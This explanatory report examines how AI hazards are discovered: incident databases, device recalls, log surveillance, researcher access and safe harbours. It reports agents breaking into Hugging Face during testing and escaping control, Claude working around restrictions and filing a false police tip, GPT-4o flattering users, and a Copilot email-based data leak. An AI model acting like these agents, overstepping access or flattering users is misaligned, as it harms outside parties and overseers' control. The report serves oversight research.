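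California's own case centres on such testing. California filed it on 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It wants a court to order changes, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations.

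In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says OpenAI admitted to its investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The attorney general's office had served a subpoena, a legal order to produce information, on 30 September. The state got the number during its investigation, and the complaint made it public. A private claimant would normally have to file a suit first and then wait for disclosure.

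The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in. It also said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

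The case has just begun, and these are still allegations. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret without a description of each incident. An agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into another company's servers might both count as a loss of control, and OpenAI hasn't yet given the state enough detail to tell them apart.

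## How hazards in deployed AI systems have come to light

California had to investigate OpenAI to learn how often the company had lost control of its agents. Outsiders rarely get such a count for any AI system, so researchers who study how AI hazards come to light rely mostly on news stories.

### Counts built from news

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) records how 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024, all taken from the crowdsourced repository AIAAIC, came to public attention. Some incidents had more than one source, so the rows add up to 225.

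| Who disclosed the incident | Incidents | Share of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and members of the public | 76 | 38% |
| News media | 49 | 24% |
| Police, courts and regulators | 46 | 23% |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | 22 | 11% |
| AI developers | 6 | 3% |
| Organisations using the AI | 4 | 2% |
| Data repositories, social media platforms and forums | 3 | 1% |
| Whistleblowers | 3 | 1% |
| Hackers testing systems in good faith | 2 | 1% |
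| Not stated | 14 | 7% |

These counts come from the first version of the paper, dated March 2025. In the journal version, revised that September, Hadan and colleagues still call reporting by developers and adopters "rare".

Victims and the public have the largest share, partly because of the kind of incident in the sample. Malicious people were responsible for 51 of the 202 incidents, mostly through fake images and impersonation. Victims can discover such incidents without a surveillance system, as when a woman finds a fake nude picture of herself online. The table shows how the public found out, which isn't always how the first alert was raised. If a regulator fines a company after a user complains, the record may mention only the regulator.

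*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 entries then in the AI Incident Database, another public collection, and 4,743 reports about them. The entries list who built the system, who used it and who was harmed, but not who first noticed the problem. The database's editors had hoped that the companies involved would add their own accounts, but only 48 of the incidents had a response of any kind. Among new incidents after the editors began collecting responses in 2023, 5.8% had one.

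A database like this exaggerates the role of journalists, because an incident usually gets in only if somebody has published a story about it. Suppose 100 hazards come to light, 20 through journalists and 80 through everyone else. If all the journalists' discoveries appear in the news but only a quarter of the others do, the database has 40 entries. Half of those came from journalists, although journalists discovered only a fifth of the hazards. The stories can also leave the original source unclear, as in the corporate-fraud study.

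The number of entries also depends on a few people's work. The top seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the database, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). New reports fell in 2022, but *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the drop to a gap in data collection rather than to safer AI.

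Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and checked whether the companies involved had told their investors. Companies listed in the US must describe their important risks in public filings. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filings from both before and after the incident. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of these cases (1.7%), and in half of them the filings didn't mention even the general type of risk. The filings omitted the risk type in 33% of cases involving system failures and 98% of cases involving harms to society, such as disinformation.

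The 1.7% covers only incidents disclosed to investors. Companies may have discovered others, or admitted them elsewhere, such as in a blog post. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, it suggests that investor disclosure is a poor channel for learning about AI hazards. The law requires companies to disclose what could hurt their shareholders, and many of these harms fell on other people.

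### Harms that don't make the news

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) studied 499 incidents and pointed out that incident databases define an incident as a single event, so harm that builds up over months or years is unlikely to appear in them. Private harm is also easy to miss.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to estimate how much the news misses. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users came for support. After removing duplicates and general articles, they found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 in the OECD's news-based monitor.

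Mengesha and colleagues estimated the true number from a figure OpenAI published in October 2025, that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They assumed the same rate for other chatbots and put the number of Americans using chatbots each week at about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. That gives roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

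The estimate also depended on how often the chatbots responded badly. The rates used, based on OpenAI's own test results, were 60% up to July 2025, 20% for August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. This gave about 2.4 million conversations with a bad response in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

These numbers are probably too high. OpenAI ran its tests on "challenging" conversations, and ordinary conversations are presumably easier to handle. Most bad responses also don't lead to an injury, whereas most of the news cases involved a death or self-harm. But even if the estimate for 2025 is a hundred times too high, there were still 40,000 bad responses that year and only three cases in the news.

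By this estimate, the share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third, and the number that went badly rose only because three times as many people were having them. The increase in news cases in 2025 could therefore give the false impression that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices that use AI come under the older system of mandatory reports and recalls, so the record of their hazards depends less on news coverage. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation. The researchers also looked for each device in the FDA's MAUDE database and in manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries.

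| Where they found reports about the device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Devices with reports were much more likely to be recalled, but 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no reports. The makers may have found those faults themselves, or the study's search by company and device name may have missed some reports. The other 21 recalls didn't necessarily begin with a report, because the study counted reports from any time, including after the recall, and some European notices may only have announced the recall.

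The reports about recalled devices most often concerned how people used them (12 devices), the software (11) and wrong or unexpected output (10). However, 29 of the 43 recalled devices combined software with hardware, so some of the faults may have had nothing to do with AI. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. That gap is suggestive, but the evidence was weak after accounting for other differences. For devices with no information about a study, the estimated recall rate was 1.39 times that of devices with a study (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52).

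A median of 15 months is slow by the standards of chatbots, whose developers may replace the underlying model several times in that period.

### Four cases

The four cases below show in more detail who noticed what. They were chosen to cover different channels, so they don't indicate how common each channel is. The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases arose partly in testing or internal use, not in released products, but both affected outsiders.

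| Case | Where it arose | First alert | Delay before the first alert | Verification | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Released product | Users, April 2025 | At most three days | OpenAI's review | Old version restored from 28 April |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Testing | OpenAI, 20 July 2026, after the victim had announced a break-in | Nine days | OpenAI and outside investigators | Test blocked on 20 July |
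| Claude's actions on real websites | Testing and internal use | Anthropic | About two months for a false police tip | Anthropic's review | Live internet access suspended for internal tests |
| Data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Released product | Outside researchers, January 2025 | Unknown | Microsoft | Fixed in May 2025 |

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within a day or two, users were posting screenshots in which the model praised absurd business ideas or congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI later said that it had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

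*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's testing of the update. The update did well in automated tests, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users of the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have blocked a release. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well.

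OpenAI's A/B test had many users and a proper comparison group, but it measured what people liked, which was the wrong outcome. People tend to like flattery, so a more flattering model would score higher. Adding users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

OpenAI had recognised the problem by 27 April. It changed the model's instructions that night, and the next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

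Under the coding rule, the first alert came from users. The testers' unease should have led to more checks, but it doesn't count as an alert because they had not linked the update to a harm. OpenAI was also monitoring its own data over those two days, so users may not deserve all the credit.

The flattery was unusually easy to notice because everyone got the new version at about the same time and could compare it with the one they had used the week before. If it had increased a little every month, users might have got used to it. The conversations in the Raine lawsuit also involved GPT-4o, but they took place over months and nobody else was reading them.

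### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, includes several warnings from before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission |
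| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | A second alert followed an outage. Staff took the affected system offline, and tests resumed two days later |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
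| 19 July | A third alert pointed to unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the harm, but it did not link the break-in to OpenAI's agents in its announcement. Similarly, German doctors saw an outbreak of malformations before anyone suspected thalidomide. OpenAI made the link to its agents, so under the rule, the credit goes to the maker.

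That credit needs some qualification. The alert on 19 July concerned a different set of actions, and at first nobody at OpenAI connected it with Hugging Face. Staff then found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced, and said it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Hugging Face might therefore have identified OpenAI without help, though probably later.

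The more worrying delay is the 23 days between the alert on 27 June and the discovery on 20 July. The first two alerts reached people who could have stopped the tests, but they treated each as a separate technical problem, much as American road-safety officials did with GM's stalling engines and failed airbags. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how much it mattered that the agents were communicating with each other. The company says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

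Forlini (2026) concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate. A later experiment by OpenAI supports this. OpenAI ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on records of the incident, and the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had not been using this system in the tests where the incident occurred, although it seems to have been a suitable tool. The system may do worse on an unfamiliar incident than on a known one.

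### Anthropic's review of its own agents

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

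In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Hugging Face could tell that someone had broken in. The police had little chance of recognising what had happened to them, because they receive false tips from people too and this one had been marked as spam. Only Anthropic had the records that showed where the tip came from. If it had not checked them, or had not disclosed what it found, probably nobody else would have known.

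The case therefore counts as a discovery by the maker, and it is a good argument for makers to search their own records. But two months is a long time when the evidence is on the company's own computers. If the police had believed a false tip, they could have pursued an innocent person well before Anthropic noticed. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's judgement about which actions were worth reporting and how serious they were.

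### A data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files to answer questions about them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak private company data by sending the employee an email. The employee did not have to click on anything.

Microsoft confirmed the flaw, rated it critical and fixed it on its own servers in May. Aim Labs made it public in June, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025). Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

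Outside researchers at Aim Labs found this hazard before it was known to have hurt anyone. Clinicians can't do that, because a case report describes a patient who has already been harmed. Aim Labs could send emails to a copy of the product that it controlled, so it didn't need Microsoft's permission or access to the model's inner workings. A harm that builds up over months of conversation would be much harder to test this way.

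The flaw in Copilot took about four months to fix, and customers did not know about it during that time. Keeping it secret was reasonable, because customers could not have fixed Copilot themselves and publishing the flaw would have helped attackers. But when a flaw is kept secret, the people at risk can't pressure the company to fix it, so they have to rely on its good faith.

### Complete logs

An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can record every request and reply. A drug company, by contrast, doesn't know what happens after a patient swallows a pill, and a carmaker used to learn little about a car after it left the dealer. Surveillance worked for RotaShield and the ASR hip because it had a known number of users, comparison groups and a defined outcome. The developer's records provide the first two, since it can compare users of a new version with people still using an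 older one, but it has to define the outcome itself. OpenAI's 0.15% figure came from this kind of data, and no outsider could have calculated it.

Logs also avoid the under-reporting that weakens case reports, because harmful replies are in the log whether or not anyone complains.

Conversation logs are much more useful for detecting a chatbot's bad behaviour than for measuring the harm it causes. They can show that a chatbot gave a suicidal user a terrible reply, but not whether the user was hurt after the conversation ended. Finding that out would require linking the logs to health or death records, which raises serious privacy problems. Even with those records, a simple comparison with other users would be misleading, because people who talk to a chatbot about suicide were already at higher risk.

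Developers don't have logs of every use of their models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't see what they do with it. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their data.

### Searching logs with AI

Other AI models can read all of these conversations, which are too many for people to read. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI used its models' recorded reasoning, actions and answers to look for similar behaviour in millions of past runs. Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to classify their 9,001 incidents, and its classifications closely matched a human's on a sample of 100.

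This may partly solve the problem of false alarms, which has made open-ended searches of health records disappointing. To see the problem, suppose a dangerous kind of reply occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, so 100 million conversations contain 1,000 cases. An automatic filter that is cheap to run catches 900 of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 100,000. That is too many for a team of humans to check, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged conversations are real cases.

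A more capable model can then read everything the filter flagged. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones, 810 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms remain, so almost half of what reaches the human reviewers is real. A drug-safety centre can't easily do the same, because checking a case often means asking a busy doctor for more details, whereas a chatbot's responses are already in the log.

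The calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. If both miss the same subtle kind of manipulation, the second check won't help. Somebody also has to specify what the models should look for, or at least recognise a new kind of problem when a search finds one. Before April 2025, OpenAI had the logs and the models to search them, but it had no release test for flattery.

### Silent changes and shared flaws

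Developers can change a model overnight without telling anyone, so they can correct problems very quickly. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, while the 93,000 people with an ASR hip implant needed surgery to have it replaced.

Because companies can change an AI system after releasing it, outsiders have more trouble confirming faults. If nobody can reproduce a fault a week after a researcher reports it, the company may have fixed it or the original finding may have been wrong. GM caused similar confusion when it improved its ignition switch without changing the part number. A report about an AI product is much more useful if it records the exact version of the model, as Australia's joint replacement registry does for hip implants, but users often can't see which version they are using.

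Many products can share one flaw because different companies build on the same model. Aim Labs warned that other assistants with a similar design could have weaknesses like Copilot's. A hospital, a bank and a school that use the same model might each see one strange failure and dismiss it. The model's developer could see all three if the customers let it keep the logs and someone compared them.

Companies that only use somebody else's AI seem to know less about its risks. In the study of investor filings, they had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 24% of their incidents, compared with 58% for companies that had provided the system. Allmendinger and colleagues note that providers can change a system without notifying the companies that use it.

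### Who does the surveillance

Most of these differences favour formal surveillance. Complete logs, staged releases and automated search make it easier to find patterns that no single user could see, and shared flaws make pooling the data more valuable. Surveillance is also needed more when conversations are private, because often no doctor, colleague or passer-by could notice the harm. Surveillance should therefore be able to find a larger share of hazards for AI than it has for drugs.

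The main exception is that unannounced changes make surveillance harder for everyone but the developer. Developers currently hold nearly all the useful data, so surveillance of AI mostly means companies monitoring themselves. Fujitsu similarly had a detailed log of Horizon's faults, but it didn't help the subpostmasters until a court made the Post Office hand it over.

Regulators get much less information. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports go to different authorities, with no duty to combine or publish them. California's law covers only a few developers and mainly concerns catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control. New York's, which applies from 2027, is similarly narrow. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction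 that required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. So nobody has the job of pooling reports about chatbots the way American officials pooled reports about RotaShield.

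## Researcher access to AI systems

Developers hold nearly all the data on how their AI systems behave in use, so outsiders' level of access limits which hazards they can find. There are roughly five levels of access.

| Access | A hazard it could expose | A hazard it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | A chatbot that praises a plan to stop taking medication | A dangerous reply that occurs once in 100,000 conversations |
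| Programming interface with fixed versions | A new version that handles suicidal users worse than the last one | A fault in the finished product's memory or filters |
| Model weights | Safety training that a little further training removes | A harm that depends on how people use the product |
| Usage logs | Emotional dependence that grows over months of conversation | A security flaw that nobody has exploited yet |
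| Internal documents | A risk that the company knows about and hasn't disclosed | A risk that nobody at the company has noticed |

Anyone with an account can test the public product, but testing by hand is slow. A researcher who holds 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing a reply that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. By the rule of three, the researcher would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance.

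A programming interface, or API, lets the researcher's own software send the prompts. If each conversation costs one cent, 300,000 conversations cost $3,000. When the developer keeps old versions available, the researcher can also run the same prompts on two versions and see what changed. But an API often gives access to the model without the rest of the product. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders have trouble telling why a closed system blocked something. A filter may have caught the question, the model may have declined to answer, or the user interface may have cut off the answer.

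Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Someone who has them can run the model privately, examine its internal activity and train it further, and the developer can't change that copy or take it back. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence up to June 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral all release weights. DeepSeek also publishes snapshots of its models from partway through training. The index gave these four companies a D- or an F for safety overall. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the highest grades, but they keep the weights of their leading models private. The models that outsiders can examine most closely therefore come from companies that seem to do the least safety work.

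Usage logs are much harder to get. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and usage data was among the areas where they disclosed least. A company could let researchers study its logs without handing over transcripts by running their analyses on its own servers and releasing only the totals, much as American insurers do for the Sentinel drug-safety system. This works well for counting a known problem but badly for recognising a new one, which usually requires someone to read the odd conversations.

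Internal documents mostly reach outsiders through leaks and lawsuits, although some contracted examiners see them too.

### What stops outside researchers

Researchers could rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust without the company's permission. To test most leading AI systems, they need an account with the company that runs the system, and the terms of service often forbid the test. A researcher who asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, to see whether it refuses, can break the same rule as someone who wants to build one.

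AI companies can close the accounts of researchers who investigate their systems. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work, and gave no warning or reason. People suspended in such cases can lose hundreds of dollars in fees. This evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and from informal conversations with colleagues, so it doesn't show how common bans are, and it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

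Lawsuits are a more remote but more frightening risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around a technical barrier protecting copyrighted work. It isn't clear when a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards violates either law. OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of hacking over tests of OpenAI's model that the newspaper used in a copyright lawsuit. In 2022 the Department of Justice said it would not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't clearly extend to research on problems such as racist output, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.

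Money is also an obstacle. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic usually gives approved outside researchers $1,000 in API credits and that OpenAI gives up to $1,000. If a short conversation costs one cent, $1,000 pays for 100,000 of them, which is enough for many studies, but it covers few tests that each involve an agent working for hours.

Unannounced updates can spoil a study even when the researcher has permission and money. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time and the company fixes the fault halfway through the study, the researcher would report a rate of 1%, which was not true of either version. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers often need continuing access to a model that doesn't change.

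### How a safe harbour works

A safe harbour addresses the legal risk to researchers and sometimes the risk of account bans. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers (a legal safe harbour) and not to close their accounts (a technical one). On 20 January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, announced its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). The table compares this statement with the earlier proposal.

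| Clause | HackerOne | Longpre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone whose conduct qualifies | Anyone who follows the company's disclosure rules |
| What conduct | Good-faith testing for flaws or unintended outcomes, designed to avoid harm | Testing any behaviour of the system, including behaviour the usage policy forbids |
| Notice | Report the research to the company, and ask first about doubtful cases | Report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days |
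| Legal promise | No legal action, and a limited exemption from the terms of service | No legal action, and a waiver of the terms for this research |
| Accounts | No specific promise | Reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts, an appeals process, and reinstatement after mistakes |
| Still forbidden | For example, withholding findings until paid, needless damage, taking sensitive data, or copying the system to build a rival | Violating privacy, disrupting systems, destroying data |

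Both texts base protection on what people do, regardless of their job or university. That helps independent researchers, who rarely have a legal department. Protection then depends heavily on what "good faith" means. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so their promise gives little protection to someone whose findings embarrass them. HackerOne advises companies not to decide this unilaterally or withdraw protection afterwards.

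A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. Suppose a researcher poses as a depressed 14-year-old to test a tutoring chatbot that runs on another company's model. The tutoring company's promise not to sue would not stop the model's developer from suing. HackerOne's safe harbour wording would, however, commit the tutoring company to say publicly, if asked, that the research was in good faith. Companies also cannot waive criminal law, so a researcher who gets an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material may still have committed a crime.

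The HackerOne text covers research "reported to us", so it may not protect someone who tests a system, finds nothing wrong and never files a report.

### What developers have adopted

After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI expanded its safe harbour, which had covered ordinary security research, to include "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, none of the seven developers they assessed offered comprehensive protection.

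A much broader survey suggests that partial protection was still uncommon a year later. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and tracked changes to them until August 2025. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and 67% of those policies had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the other policies. In total, about 54 companies, or one in five, had such a clause, and some of these clauses may cover only traditional security research.

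HackerOne's text makes adoption easier, but companies have to opt in to the AI version, while new programmes get the version for ordinary security research by default. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI selects members of its testing network and commissions their work. Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Under the policy, researchers were not to tell anyone else about a flaw without notice from the company, though Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

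The technical half of the proposal has fared worse. Longpre and colleagues wanted universities or non-profits to decide who gets research access, so that companies couldn't favour friendly researchers. In June 2026 the developers still made most of these choices themselves. Anthropic reserved deeper access for what it called "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", according to the Future of Life Institute, and OpenAI reserved it for trusted assessors. Google DeepMind said researchers it funds "may receive access" to its models and infrastructure. OpenAI has given $7.5 million to a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, but this funding doesn't guarantee researchers access to OpenAI's models.

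### FLARE-AI

A researcher who finds a flaw still has to work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security agencies, incident databases and others. Three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Mandatory questions ranged from four on an OpenAI form to as many as 20 on one from the US cybersecurity agency. Yet most forms had no standard place for details that developers need, such as the model's version and whether the reporter reached it through a website, an API or another company's product.

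These differences matter most when one flaw affects several companies' systems. The same trick can sometimes get past the safeguards of many chatbots, but whoever finds it has to fill in a separate form for each developer. Many people will presumably report it to only one. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports on to competitors.

FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one. The team developed it by consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academics. The form works like this:

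1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence could be illegal.
3. Otherwise, the first two answers determine whether the form treats the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and it shows only the relevant questions. Six are mandatory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
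4. The software produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' computers can read.
5. The reporter can download the report and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list. The software suggests some, such as the developer of the model named in the report, a security agency or a public incident database.

Experts who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted every detail. Keeping most questions optional is a sensible compromise, but many reports will probably lack the details that developers asked for.

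FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, which protects reporters and gives attackers less to steal. It therefore distributes reports without pooling them, so a pattern will emerge only if reporters choose the same recipient and someone there compares the reports.

In early trials, security researchers used prototypes of the FLARE-AI form to report flaws they had already found, and the team fixed problems such as confusing terms. Nobody has yet shown that the form brings in more reports or gets flaws fixed sooner. The team consulted mainly North American and European organisations, and no hospitals or doctors' associations, although a psychiatrist may be the first person to see a patient harmed by a chatbot.

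### Official incident reports

FLARE-AI is voluntary, and it doesn't prepare the reports that regulators require. Several proposals would give governments a larger role. *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends three kinds of reports: mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports of incidents the mandate doesn't cover, and reports from the public. An independent agency would investigate serious cases, as transport accident investigators do. In the US, a federal advisory committee has recommended "adverse event reporting" for AI, and bills in Congress have proposed a voluntary system at the government's standards institute.

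*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. Wei and Heim warn against using one system both to learn from mistakes and to punish them. An engineer is unlikely to voluntarily report a near miss to an agency that might fine the company for it. They propose separate systems instead. The US aviation regulator, for instance, has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians.

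The two proposals are compatible, but Wei and Heim's point about separation seems more important than an exact list of reporters. A mandatory system would be weak by itself, as device makers' late reports show, and a purely voluntary one would also miss a lot, which CSET says has happened in American healthcare.

Reporting can work very well when people can tell what caused an incident. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator, whereas the typical study of drug reactions found that about 6% were reported. A pilot usually knows when the plane has hit a bird. Many AI harms are more like drug reactions, because the user may not realise that the product contributed. An official reporting system would therefore need developers to search their own logs, in addition to collecting reports from people. It should also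 require companies to disclose how many people used the version in question, so that analysts can calculate an incident rate.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms and search engines to give researchers data. It creates a permanent right, unlike the one-off settlement that opened GSK's rosiglitazone trials. It covers services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated.

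To get non-public data, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must need the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to public health or elections, or to study what companies are doing about them. They must also publish their results free of charge.

The researcher applies to a national regulator. If the regulator in the country where the company is based approves the application, it sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides whether to accept the changes.

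This part of the law became usable on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. A simpler right to collect public data had applied for longer and also covers researchers at non-profits. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made even this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for three violations, including obstructing researchers. X's terms of service had forbidden researchers to collect public data independently, much as AI developers' terms forbid some tests.

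Article 40 wouldn't automatically give researchers access to a chatbot's logs. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation, but the duty to provide data begins only after a service is designated. A designation that covered only search might also leave out the private conversations that matter most for mental health. Article 40 also covers access to data but not testing, so it doesn't provide stable model versions or protect a researcher's account.

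Still, the procedure would suit AI rather well. An independent official chooses the researchers, and a company that objects has to offer an alternative.

### Developers' objections

Privacy is the best reason to restrict access to logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and removing names doesn't help much when a conversation describes someone's job, town and divorce. Running the analysis on the company's servers and releasing only totals for large groups would remove most of the risk. Researchers who need to read conversations could ask users to donate them. But volunteers aren't typical users, and people who have been badly harmed may be unable to volunteer.

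Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold a leading model's weights, since a rival could copy them, but a weaker reason to deny researchers stable versions of the model or suspend their accounts for safety testing. A developer could also let researchers run experiments on the model inside its own secure systems without releasing the weights.

Misuse is harder to deal with because a researcher trying to extract instructions for a weapon looks the same as a criminal doing it, at least until one of them reports the result. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour judges conduct afterwards, so a criminal who broke the law or hid the findings would get no protection. That answers the legal worry, but the company still has to decide immediately whether to block the account. They suggest letting universities vet researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys, with the university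 responsible for any misuse. This should work for most topics, but a few, such as designing dangerous viruses, probably need closer supervision than a university can offer.

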